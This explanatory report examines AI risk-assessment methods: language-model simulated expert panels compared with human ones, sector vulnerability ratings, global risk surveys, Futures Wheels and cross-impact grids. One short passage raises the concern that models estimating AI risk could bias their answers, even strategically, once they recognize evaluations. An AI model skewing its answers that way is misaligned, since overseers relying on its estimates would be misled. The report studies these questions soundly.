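To test the effect of evidence, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the names of the agents and benchmarks with labels and removed the descriptions. The correlation on Cybench dropped from above 0.85 to around zero or below. On BountyBench it dropped only to about 0.82, because the table of scores was still informative. With labels alone, one persona estimated 32.5% for "Model J" because that fit the spacing of the other scores. With names, the same persona estimated 30%, on the grounds that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but stronger than o3-mini.

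The panel evidently used the descriptions, but some of them contained hints about the answer. The Cybench description of Claude 4 Opus, for example, includes the phrase "higher success rate". Part of the improvement may therefore come from hints that no one would have when estimating a real risk.

### Comparison with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the malware workshop with the personas, this time taking them through both rounds. In the original workshop, Group A, with three experts, and Group B, with two, had disagreed about how much AI helps criminals, by an average of 16.6 percentage points over five questions. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by only 5.0 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. The Opus estimates were generally higher than Group A's, which puts them nearly 30 points above Group B's.

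The human groups were so small and their estimates so far apart that a simulated panel could easily come closer to one group than the other group did. On one question, both simulated panels gave estimates of 51% to 61%, while the humans gave 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the benchmark task in this question had taken people a long time without being especially difficult, which may explain the gap.

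Murray and colleagues could make a broader comparison because they had human answers for a whole ransomware scenario. (Fritz is an author of both studies.) They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate a panel of five personas and ran only one round, because a second hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. This agreement is weak evidence of skill, because both panels knew the baseline and AI was supposed to raise it, which left a narrow range of answers. Suppose the baseline is 60% and, unlike real experts, nine humans and five personas all pick numbers at random between 60% and 100%. The two panels' averages would typically differ by about 5 points, or 6% of the average answer of 80%.

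The simulated panel's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The risk model multiplies these estimates, so the gaps compound. If the simulated panel's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack are each half the human ones, its total is an eighth of the human total. The human experts' estimate of the increase in risk for the whole scenario was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

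The simulated panel also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI. This is inconsistent, because the model had been told that the more capable AI could also solve all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged how relevant the hardest task was to the attack and neglected the others. The team may also have ranked the tasks wrongly, or the human experts may have looked more consistent because they saw all the tasks side by side and made their answers rise in order.

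### What agreement could mean

If a simulated panel and a human panel both give a step of an attack a 50% chance of success, both may have worked out roughly the right answer. They may also agree because they learned from the same material. If security companies exaggerate how often ransomware gangs succeed, experts who read their reports and a model trained on those reports will make the same mistake. A third possibility is that the model, prompted to play a cybersecurity expert, repeats what such experts usually say, whatever the evidence.

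Imitation could still be useful for forecasting what a human panel would say without convening one, but it would reproduce the experts' errors. A simulated panel that matched the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate for Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have been just as wrong as they were.

Removing the evidence helps to detect imitation, because an estimate that stays the same must come from the training data or the persona. The best test of accuracy would use questions that experts got wrong and whose answers became known only after the model was trained. Shared material and imitation would both lead the model to the experts' wrong answer, so a simulated panel that got these questions right would show some skill of its own. Neither study reports such a test. The workshop results appeared after both models' training cutoffs, which let Lorenz and Fritz rule out only the simplest kind of copying.

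### Five personas, one model

Murray and colleagues' simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. It would be a mistake to read this as confidence, because all five personas come from one model and share its errors. If each persona's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two personas have correlation ρ, the average of *n* personas has an error of about

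σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

while the personas' spread around their own average is only about σ × √(1 − ρ). With σ at 20 percentage points and ρ at 0.9, five personas have a spread of about 6 points, but their average is typically off by about 19. Adding a thousand more personas would hardly reduce that error.

One of Lorenz and Fritz's checks suggests that personas make little difference. When they replaced the five specialist personas with five identical superforecaster personas, the estimates in the malware study changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. They concluded that the Delphi structure mattered more than the personas' knowledge. But both versions used that structure, so the check can't show that it helped.

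Changing the underlying model can matter far more. The extended study put SaferAI's ransomware questions to both models. For the most capable AI in the survey, the median answers after discussion were:

| Factor | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attacks a year for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Both simulated panels listed the same obstacles to growth, such as police action and a limited number of ransomware operators to work with, but quantified their effects very differently. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were far above the humans' and those of SaferAI's Sonnet 4.5 panel were below them, so no single correction factor would fix simulated estimates. Jackson and colleagues sensibly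 rank comparing models above comparing prompts in their research priorities.

### Finding a badly worded question

The main advantage of a simulated panel is that researchers can rerun it with one thing changed. For example, they can leave out a report to measure how much it influences the model's estimates, which they can't do with a person who has already read it. Repeating the ransomware study took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1.

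These reruns showed that one of the questions was ambiguous. It asked for the average ransom, and the experts' worksheet listed 30% as the share of firms that pay and $550,000 as the average payment among those firms. The team wanted the average among firms that pay, but the wording could also mean the average over all successful attacks, including those where the firm pays nothing, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. Four of the five personas in each panel started from the lower figure, while the human experts started from $550,000. Because the risk model already includes the chance that a firm pays, using the lower figure would count the 30% twice and make the ransom losses less than a third of what they should be.

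The discussion made the error worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. Only one persona had interpreted the question as intended, and it estimated $575,000. After reading that the panel's average was $254,000, it cut its estimate to $275,000, citing its position as an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran the panels again, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was between $550,000 and $580,000.

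A mediator could not have found this problem from the written explanations alone, because the Opus 4.1 personas mentioned the $165,000 only in the model's intermediate reasoning. Lorenz and Fritz also had another language model sort 1,862 explanations from people and simulated experts by the kinds of argument they used. These categories explained only 1.8% of the variation in estimated uplift beyond what the question and the panel explained. About half of the simulated experts' explanations cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human ones. Since the first round had no feedback to cite, nearly all of their second-round explanations must have done so. The prompt encouraged this by showing the summary and asking for a justification, but the pattern is still a reason to keep the first-round estimates.

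Adding evidence can show whether an estimate changes in response, but not whether it changes by the right amount. Lorenz and Fritz had a GPT-5.1 panel repeat a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. When they added a few years of newer observations, which were within a millimeter of the earlier trend, the panel's median estimate for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters. A few years so close to the trend may justify a 20% reduction, but the rerun can't show whether they do, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that it does.

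### AI estimates of AI risk

Jackson and colleagues also worry that the models supplying the estimates are the same kind of system whose dangers the assessors want to measure. As models become more capable and better at recognizing evaluations, their answers could become biased, perhaps even strategically. Participants in the workshop behind the paper were divided on whether to use simulated experts at all. Officials may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate simulated one.

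A panel of language models is easier to rerun than a panel of human experts, so a developer could run 50 panels with different models and prompts and publish only the one with the lowest risk estimate. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to choose the models, prompts and number of runs in advance and to publish every result.

For now, the safest use of simulated panels is probably to prepare for human ones. With an $11 trial run, the team could have caught the problem with the ransom question before nine specialists spent weeks on the survey. The team could also have seen which estimates varied most between models and given those more of the specialists' time.

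## Rating the exposure of sectors and the links between risks

A hospital or a bank can't tell from the probability of a global catastrophe which risks it should prepare for. Saeri and colleagues therefore also asked their 2025 Delphi panel how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven kinds of actor were to each of the 24 AI risks. Two grids show the answers, with risks in the rows and sectors or actors in the columns. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the charts, suggests that someone in health care could use the sector grid to decide which AI risks to focus on.

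### What the panel rated

The team adapted the sectors from the North American Industry Classification System, a government scheme for sorting businesses, and merged some categories to keep the survey manageable. The seven actors are:

- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of specialized AI
- deployers, which build AI into products or services
- infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data
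- governance actors, which make or enforce laws and standards
- users
- affected stakeholders, such as members of the public whom AI affects even if they don't use it

Vulnerability combined exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer, directly or indirectly, if the risk occurred. Experts gave a single rating covering both, choosing from 1 (not at all vulnerable), 2 (minimally), 3 (moderately), 4 (highly) and 5 (extremely), or answered "don't know".

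A single rating that combines exposure, sensitivity and ability to recover doesn't show which of them is the problem. A newspaper that drafts most of its articles with AI is highly exposed, but it may be able to go back to human writers within a day. A charity that uses no AI but keeps refugees' records on one poorly protected computer is barely exposed but very sensitive. Both might get a 3, even though the newspaper should rely less on AI and the charity should protect its records.

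The panel ran into this problem when rating attacks on AI systems. Its median rating for users was "highly vulnerable", but one expert objected that users are sensitive to such attacks but not exposed to them. The expert considered the exposed parties to be the developers and deployers whose systems attackers break into.

Experts also rated each actor's responsibility for addressing each risk, from "not at all" to "primarily" responsible. The rating combined whether the actor should take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm.

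For each risk, an expert had to give 28 ratings (14 for sectors and 14 for actors), on top of the severity estimates. The average panelist claimed expertise in about eight risks, which would mean more than 230 ratings, so panelists probably gave some of them quickly. The team also chose panelists for their knowledge of AI risk, so an expert on privacy may know little about farming or hotels.

### Vulnerable users, responsible developers

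The panel considered users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations but not most of the direct harm. Infrastructure providers got a 2 for most risks, with exceptions including environmental harm and attacks on AI systems.

For responsibility, the order was nearly reversed. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors had medians of 4 or 5 for most risks, and affected stakeholders 2 or 3. (Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about users, whose responsibility they describe as "at most 'moderate'" in one place and moderate to high in another.)

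Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard here, since a developer that slows down to make its AI safer bears the cost while the public gets most of the benefit. They acknowledge that aviation has the same gap, where passengers are vulnerable and engineers are responsible. The gap also follows partly from the definition of responsibility, which includes skills and resources that ordinary people don't have. The moral hazard argument therefore depends less on the ratings than on the claim that AI lacks the mandatory standards and liability rules that make airlines careful.

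Some disagreements about responsibility were about the meaning of the word. One expert rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for crimes. Another thought governments had "extreme responsibility" because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. These two could agree on what governments can and should do and still give opposite ratings. Saeri and colleagues concede that although better evidence could settle many disagreements about vulnerability, disagreements about responsibility are largely about values.

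### Agreement at the extremes

The panel reached consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Sector ratings followed a similar pattern.

Saeri and colleagues define consensus as at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. Their supplement puts the second threshold at 50%, and the captions of their charts mention only the 90% condition. The differences matter, as three invented panels of 100 experts show:

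| Panel | Experts choosing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Median | Within one point | On the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 6, 30, 64 | 5 | 94% | 64% |
| B | 0, 30, 40, 30, 0 | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| C | 40, 5, 10, 5, 40 | 3 | 20% | 10% |

Panel A reaches consensus under every version of the rule, panel B only under the version with just the 90% condition, and panel C under none.

The median condition favors extreme ratings. A median of 5 requires about half the experts to choose 5, the highest rating, whereas a median of 3 is possible when hardly any choose 3. The 90% condition favors middle ratings, because three of the five levels are within one point of 3 but only two are within one point of 5. If the team used only the 90% condition to count consensus, the low figure of 14% indicates real disagreement. If it used both, some of the ratings without consensus may come from panels like B, whose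 members nearly agree.

In either case, "moderately vulnerable" is the least informative rating on the grid because, like a mean severity of 3, it can result from a panel split between high and low ratings.

### Loss of privacy in three sectors

The panel rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable sectors overall. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks, but the main risks still differ by sector. The panel considered the information sector, which includes publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies, especially vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy. The main risks for national security were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, while those for finance included fraud and attacks on AI systems. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

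Loss of privacy shows what the grid adds to a severity score. On the severity scale, this risk has one distribution for the whole world. The sector ratings divide it up:

| Sector | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Information | 4 to 5 |
| Health care | 4 |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 2 to 3 (the sector's usual range across all risks) |

Exposure ratings support decisions that the severity score alone does not. A hospital manager can see from them that privacy belongs near the top of the hospital's list, and a hotel manager can see that other problems may deserve attention first. An official with money for privacy inspectors would have a reason to send more of them to hospitals than to hotels.

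A sector can contain very different organizations. "Accommodation, food and other services" covers hotels and hair salons, but also charities and religious groups. One panelist, writing about cyberattacks, pointed out that a 2022 attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including people separated from their families by war or migration. A humanitarian organization that relied on its sector's rating would badly underestimate its own risk. Electric utilities are in the same sector as shops and warehouses, although a power failure would affect nearly everyone.

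### How harm spreads

The grid also doesn't show how harm passes from one sector to another. Suppose experts think an AI-aided attack has a 20% chance of shutting down a country's banks and a 20% chance of shutting down its shops. Those figures fit two very different situations:

| | Separate failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Why shops close | Attackers hit the shops' own systems, independently of the banks | Shops can't take payments when the banks are down |
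| Chance that both shut down | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 20% |
| Chance that shops shut down if the banks are fully protected | 20% | 0% |

Banks and shops could get the same vulnerability ratings whether or not their failures are linked. If the failures are linked, protecting the banks also protects the shops, but an official who has only the grid of ratings might spend half the budget on the shops.

The definition of sensitivity includes indirect harm, so an expert who thought of the banks could have raised the rating for shops. The finished grid would show the higher number but not the reason for it. MIT's guide says a cell reflects who is likely to feel the impact, not who should act. In the linked case, the shops would feel the impact, but it would need to be prevented at the banks.

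The survey had no place to rate links between risks, but some panelists described them in their comments. One expected that if AI made a few companies enormously rich, they would buy physical assets such as real estate and mines, pushing up prices until ordinary people couldn't afford homes. Another argued that leaks of personal data make fraud and election interference easier. A third thought that people might lose control of their affairs because millions of AI agents would interact in ways nobody had foreseen.

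Adding links between sectors would have been a lot of work. With 14 sectors, there are 14 × 13 = 182 ways for harm to pass directly from one sector to another, or 4,368 if these are counted separately for each of the 24 risks. Links between the risks themselves would be more manageable, at 24 × 23 = 552.

### Two surveys that ask about links

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities, international organizations and civil society, who answered in August and September 2025. They rated the severity of 33 global risks, from armed conflict to pollution, over one, two and ten years. The survey also asked them to suppose that a risk had arisen and to consider its potential impacts. The Forum uses these answers to show how risks are linked, so the links are based on expert opinion about what a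 risk would lead to, not on measurements of past crises.

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The Forum ranked the risks for 2026 by how many people picked each one as the top risk, which could explain the drop to 30th. Only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, picked AI. A small group of very worried respondents can put a risk in the top ten on that measure without raising its severity rating much.

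The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw AI's dangers as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years. If respondents counted AI's dangers under other risks, AI's rank depends heavily on how the Forum divided its list. A reader who looked only at the AI entry would conclude that AI hardly matters before 2028. Links from AI to misinformation and cyberattacks would help correct that impression.

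Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight center, published *Disruptions on the Horizon* in 2024. For the report, about 500 officials, foresight experts and others rated 35 possible disruptions from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and estimated when each might occur. They also said which related disruptions would become more likely if a given one occurred.

"Artificial intelligence runs wild", meaning that AI spreads faster than society can keep up with or understand, ranked 6th on likelihood and impact combined, 10th on likelihood alone and outside the top ten on impact alone. Here too, related dangers ranked higher under other names. "People cannot tell what is true and what is not" came 1st, and "Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure" came 4th.

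Like a risk matrix, the combined ranking can place a very severe disruption too low. World war had the highest impact rating of all 35 disruptions but didn't make the combined top ten. Policy Horizons Canada evidently saw the problem, because its staff put world war on a separate list of eight disruptions that they thought deserved more attention than the survey results suggested.

| | Saeri and colleagues | World Economic Forum | Policy Horizons Canada |
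|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 272 AI specialists | Over 1,300 experts in many fields | About 500 officials, foresight experts and others |
| Subjects | 24 AI risks, 14 sectors, 7 actors | 33 global risks | 35 disruptions |
| Question about links | None | What impacts could follow if this risk arose? | Which related disruptions would become more likely? |
| Meaning of a link | Not applicable | A consequence that respondents expect | A higher likelihood, with or without a cause |

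### Cause or association

The Forum asks respondents for the impacts of a risk, so its question is about cause. Respondents can still get the cause wrong, for example by linking two risks because they often see them together in the news.

The Canadian question is more ambiguous. Taken literally, it asks whether the probability of B given A is higher than the probability of B alone. That relationship always runs both ways, because

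P(B | A) ÷ P(B) = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B)) = P(A | B) ÷ P(A).

If B is 1.3 times as likely given A as it is overall, then A is also 1.3 times as likely given B, even when neither causes the other.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of very fast AI progress. With fast progress, the chance that people can no longer tell what is true is 60%, and the chance of crippling cyberattacks is 40%. Without it, the chances are 20% and 10%. The two disruptions have no effect on each other. Overall, the chance of cyberattacks is 25%, but among the futures in which people can't tell what is true, it is 32.5%. A careful respondent would therefore draw a link between them, but if a government eliminated disinformation, the chance of cyberattacks would still be 25%.

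Most respondents probably took the question to be about cause, and Policy Horizons Canada writes that one disruption "could set off others". But the estimated dates don't fit every causal explanation. On average, respondents expected that people would be unable to tell what is true in about three years and that AI would run wild in about six, so AI running wild can hardly cause the confusion, although AI in its earlier stages could.

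A survey could separate the two meanings by also asking how much less likely B would become if governments prevented A. In the example, the answer is "not at all". It would also help to have respondents write down the steps between A and B, as people do in a Futures Wheel, an exercise that traces a change through its consequences. Policy Horizons Canada's description of AI running wild does this briefly. For example, AI exploits weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and people then lose reliable access to essential services. An engineer can check these steps, unlike a line between two boxes, by finding out whether a particular water company has such a weakness and how long it could operate without its computers.

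## The Futures Wheel and the tracing of consequences

The Futures Wheel is a brainstorming exercise for tracing what a change might lead to. People write the change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in further rings. Jerome Glenn invented the method in 1971 as a graduate student in education, and corporate planners and policy advisers now use it around the world. A hospital in a sector rated vulnerable to some AI risk can use a wheel to trace how the harm might reach it.

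### Drawing a wheel

Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The group writes a trend, event or decision in the middle of a sheet of paper.
2. The leader asks what necessarily goes with it and writes each answer at the end of a spoke. These answers form the first ring.
3. The leader tells the group to forget the middle of the wheel and name the most likely consequences of each item in the first ring.
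4. The group does the same for the second ring, and continues until the picture seems useful.
5. The group removes whatever now looks unrealistic.

Some groups instead discuss each consequence first and write it down only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps out wild speculation but lets one skeptic block a surprising idea.

Here is part of an invented wheel for an AI companion chatbot, a program that offers conversation and emotional support. The middle of the wheel reads "Millions of people talk to an AI companion every day."

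| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Users tell the chatbot about their depression | Some put off seeing a doctor | Health care: clinics see patients later, when they are sicker |
| Teenagers get used to a friend who never disagrees | They find arguments with classmates harder to handle | Schools: teachers spend more time settling conflicts |
| The company stores years of intimate conversations | Police and divorce lawyers ask for the records | Law: courts must decide whether the conversations are confidential |

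The rows can affect each other. If courts hand over the conversations, users may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would weaken the first chain. A wheel can also contain contradictions. For example, a chatbot that urges its users to get help might send some of them to a doctor sooner. Glenn thinks such contradictions can be a strength of the method. Here, researchers could check whether people who use companion chatbots see doctors earlier or later than similar people who don't.

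Each arrow also marks a point where someone could intervene. The developer could have the chatbot refer depressed users to a clinic, and a legislature could settle the question of confidentiality before the first divorce case.

### Simulated participants and human ones

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models draw wheels for four uses of AI and compared the results with wheels that people drew. They chose uses at different stages of technology readiness, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (in full operation):

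| AI use | Readiness | Models' risks that counted as systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 9 | 21 of 25 |
| Soft toy that answers children's science questions | 7 | 27 of 27 |
| "Griefbot" that imitates a dead relative | 5 | 31 of 32 |
| "Death app" that matches people considering assisted dying with providers | 2 | 24 of 26 |

Each wheel had six simulated participants. All six used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but each had a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. They worked through three rings without seeing each other's answers. The attitudes mattered, because in a pilot without them over 90% of the consequences in the last ring were risks and hardly any were benefits.

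The team ran the exercise 30 times for each use. Runs produced 86 to 110 consequences on average, depending on the use. After the models sorted risks from benefits and removed duplicates, 27 to 47 risks remained. Outside experts then rated 110 risks across the four uses. Of these, 103 counted as systemic, meaning they could spread widely and significantly affect markets, public health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

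For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople, all in the United States, drew wheels individually on a website. The experts had jobs relevant to the use they considered. For instance, teachers considered the toy and psychologists considered the griefbot. Of the 84 participants, 48 worked without AI. The other 36 could ask an AI for suggestions, and together they covered every use except the chatbot.

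Without AI, the experts produced 7 to 17 risks per use and the laypeople 14 to 20, according to the paper's text. However, its breakdown by category lists 30 expert risks for the chatbot, which would exceed the models' 25. With AI suggestions, the groups produced 13 to 33 risks per use, about as many as the models.

The models tended to describe failing institutions, as in "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation". Laypeople wrote about personal harm and fear. One wrote of the griefbot that "a lot of people could die", and another thought the toy would keep children stupid. Some of the experts' answers were narrower and more practical, such as concern that a companion chatbot might not respond appropriately in a mental health crisis. A developer could already test for that problem, but not for a global overload of the courts.

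### What the raters measured

A total of 290 specialists in fields such as design, law and health care rated the risks without knowing where they came from. One group of 170 rated the models' risks, and a separate group of 120 rated the human ones. Their average ratings for the models and for people working without AI were:

| Rating | Toy: models / people | Griefbot: models / people | Death app: models / people |
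|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that said "systemic" | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Likelihood (1 to 5) | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Useful for policy (1 to 5) | 3.73 / 3.85 | 4.03 / 3.16 | 3.96 / 3.80 |
| Requires a lot of learning first (1 to 5) | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

Raters judged the models' risks to be more systemic and somewhat more severe, but harder to understand. The high systemic share is partly due to the models following instructions, because the prompt for the third ring defined "systemic" and asked for consequences that met the definition. The researchers also dropped any rater who didn't call a sample risk systemic, which may have removed people with stricter standards. They applied this filter to both groups of raters, so it doesn't explain the gap between the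 groups.

AI suggestions didn't reliably make the risks people identified more systemic. The share of "systemic" ratings rose from 52% to 66% for the griefbot, fell from 68% to 54% for the toy, and stayed at 63% for the death app. Each condition had only six experts and six laypeople per use, so these differences may be due to who took part.

The paper's abstract states that raters found the experts' risks more likely than the models'. The table pools experts and laypeople, and it doesn't show that the risks people wrote were rated more likely in general. The likelihood ratings are also opinions about opinions, and nobody has compared them with events. The models' risks for the death app, which doesn't exist, got the same average likelihood as their risks for the toy, a version of which was already in people's homes. Perhaps the raters assumed that the app had been built and was popular.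 If so, they were judging what would follow from the app and leaving out the chance that nobody ever makes it.

The team also interviewed seven specialists on the toy, the griefbot and the death app. The paper calls them "domain leaders", though four were PhD candidates. The specialists judged about 75% of the models' risks to be systemic, and set others aside as too vague, too general or not plausibly caused by the technology. One doubted that a collapse of social cohesion could be traced to griefbots.

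They also added 19 risks of their own. A child might tell only the toy about being abused, so that no school or police officer hears of it. Children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love. Discarded toys would add to electronic waste, whereas the lists from the models and the 84 participants included no environmental risks. Environmental effects were still almost absent when the team tried GPT-5, though newer and larger models might have produced some of the 19 added risks.

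### A different starting list

A later experiment tested whether the risks people start with change the wheels they draw. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had 40 young chatbot users, in 11 teams, draw wheels from a list of companion chatbot risks. Five teams got risks that AI practitioners had thought of in workshops. The other six got the same number of risks from language models that played parents, pharmacists, policymakers and others and passed ideas along a network.

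The teams that started from the models' list named more risks, especially systemic and environmental ones. This is decent evidence that a starting list matters, although there were only eleven teams. It is weaker evidence that the models' list was better, because the teams may partly have been extending the kinds of risk they had just read about.

The models also missed more than half of the risks that practitioners had raised in their workshops. Only 108 of those 244 risks (44%) matched anything that the researchers' various model setups generated, so an organization that replaced its workshop with a language model would have missed the rest.

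### Cross-impact analysis

A futures wheel shows that one development leads to another, but not how strongly. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966, adds numbers for the strength of these links. They first used it in a card game that an aluminum company gave away for its centenary. Players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether an event happened, and the back of the event's card listed how it changed the chances of other events.

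*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes a procedure in which experts choose a set of events and estimate the probability of each. For every ordered pair of events, they then estimate the new probability of the second if the first happens. With *n* events, this requires *n*² − *n* further estimates, so three events require six.

Suppose the events are that most teenagers use AI companions, that public clinics cut human counseling, and that a new law makes developers liable for harm to users. An expert might fill in the grid like this:

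| | Teenagers use companions | Clinics cut counseling | Liability law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| If teenagers use companions | – | 40% | 60% |
| If clinics cut counseling | 80% | – | 70% |
| If the law passes | 72% | 42% | – |

The answers must be consistent with each other. Teenagers use companions in 60 of 100 imagined futures, and clinics cut counseling in 40% of those, or 24. Clinics cut counseling in 30 of the 100 futures, so teenagers must use companions in 24 of those 30, which is the 80% in the grid. An expert who wrote 50% there would imply that both happen in 15 futures instead of 24, and would need to change at least one answer.

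Gordon uses a looser test, which compares each answer only with the initial probabilities. For events A and B, the limits are

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) ÷ P(B) ≤ P(A | B) ≤ P(A) ÷ P(B).

If A has a 50% chance and B a 60% chance, they occur together in at least 10 and at most 50 of 100 futures, so the probability of A given B must be between 17% and 83%.

The grid also limits how likely each combination of events can be. If the events were independent, all three would happen in 9% of futures (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5). The expert's answers imply a figure between 15% and 21%. The probability that clinics cut counseling while neither of the other two events happens is at most 6%. The exact figures depend on how all three events interact, which answers about pairs can't determine. For larger sets, Gordon uses a Monte Carlo simulation that adjusts the odds of the remaining events after each one.

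Planners can then change a number and see what else changes. Suppose the government guarantees counseling, so that clinics can't cut it. Teenagers use companions in 36 of the 70 futures without cuts, or 51%, so the guarantee seems to reduce the chance of widespread use from 60% to 51%. As with the links in the Policy Horizons Canada survey, this holds only if the link is causal, meaning that the cuts drive teenagers to chatbots.

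Gordon mixes up causal effects and conditional probabilities in his own example. In his grid for the chemical industry, a sixfold growth in the use of plastics raises the chance of more government intervention from 20% to 30%, while intervention lowers the chance of that growth from 15% to 10%. Both are reasonable as causal effects, since pollution leads to rules and rules slow the industry down, but they contradict each other as conditional probabilities. The first implies that both events happen in 4.5% of futures and the second implies 2%, a discrepancy that his looser test doesn't catch.

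The method is also laborious, since 10 events require 90 answers and 40 require 1,560. Gordon warns that respondents are likely to tire before they finish. He adds that at least some applications depend on people judging conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones, which was unproved when he wrote.

### Sorting the claimed benefits

Advocates claim several benefits for these exercises. UNDP's *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme, presents the wheel as a way to reveal indirect consequences as well as direct ones. The evidence for such claims varies:

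| Claimed benefit | Kind of evidence | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missed consequences | Partly measured | Zhou and colleagues counted more risks from teams with the models' starting list |
| Exposing hidden assumptions | Reported by participants | Specialists told Fröhling and colleagues that working through risks brings out unstated assumptions |
| Shared understanding | Reported by participants | The same specialists said it helps colleagues align their views |
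| Finding places to intervene | Asserted | Gordon describes how to test policies on a grid, but not whether the policies then worked |

Even the measured benefit is evidence for the starting list more than for the wheel. Every team in Zhou and colleagues' experiment drew a wheel, as did all 84 people in the earlier study, so neither study can show that a wheel turns up more than an ordinary list would. The specialists' comments in Fröhling and colleagues' interviews were also about reading a list rather than drawing a wheel. Some said that a ready-made list saved them from starting with a blank page, and one said it contained risks they had never thought about in that way.

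Arithmetic is enough to show that a cross-impact grid can expose contradictory answers. Testing whether experts' forecasts improve after they fix the contradictions would require forecasts with known outcomes.

Glenn reprints a wheel about a future voice-controlled videocassette recorder that would search remote libraries, take electronic payments and recommend programs based on what its owner had watched. All of these features arrived, though in streaming services, which helped make the recorder obsolete. This is one success, chosen by the method's inventor, so it is weak evidence of how often wheels are right. A fairer test would randomly assign groups to draw wheels or write plain lists of a new technology's consequences, then score both against what had happened five years later.

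### Vivid chains and missing branches

Glenn himself warns against assuming that the consequences on a wheel will happen. The format makes this assumption easy to make because a story with a clear cause at every step feels more believable as it gets more detailed, although each added step can only make the whole story less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Take a chain of four steps from the chatbot wheel: users confide in the chatbot, some of them put off seeing a doctor, clinics get sicker patients, and emergency rooms fill up. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole chain is

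0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

Glenn's instruction to forget the middle of the wheel probably makes this easier to overlook, because people filling in the outer ring stop thinking about everything that has to happen first. Fröhling and colleagues told their models to state every consequence as certain and already happening, so their list contains lines such as "Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally".

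A Futures Wheel contains many chains, and a planner may need only one of them to matter. If 20 independent chains each have about a 6% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is about 72%. If all 20 share the same first step, that chance is about 47%, because none of them can happen without that step. A wheel of unlikely chains can therefore still justify some general preparation, such as better records of chatbot-related emergencies, even when no single chain justifies much spending. The simplest safeguard is to write a rough probability beside each arrow after the brainstorming.

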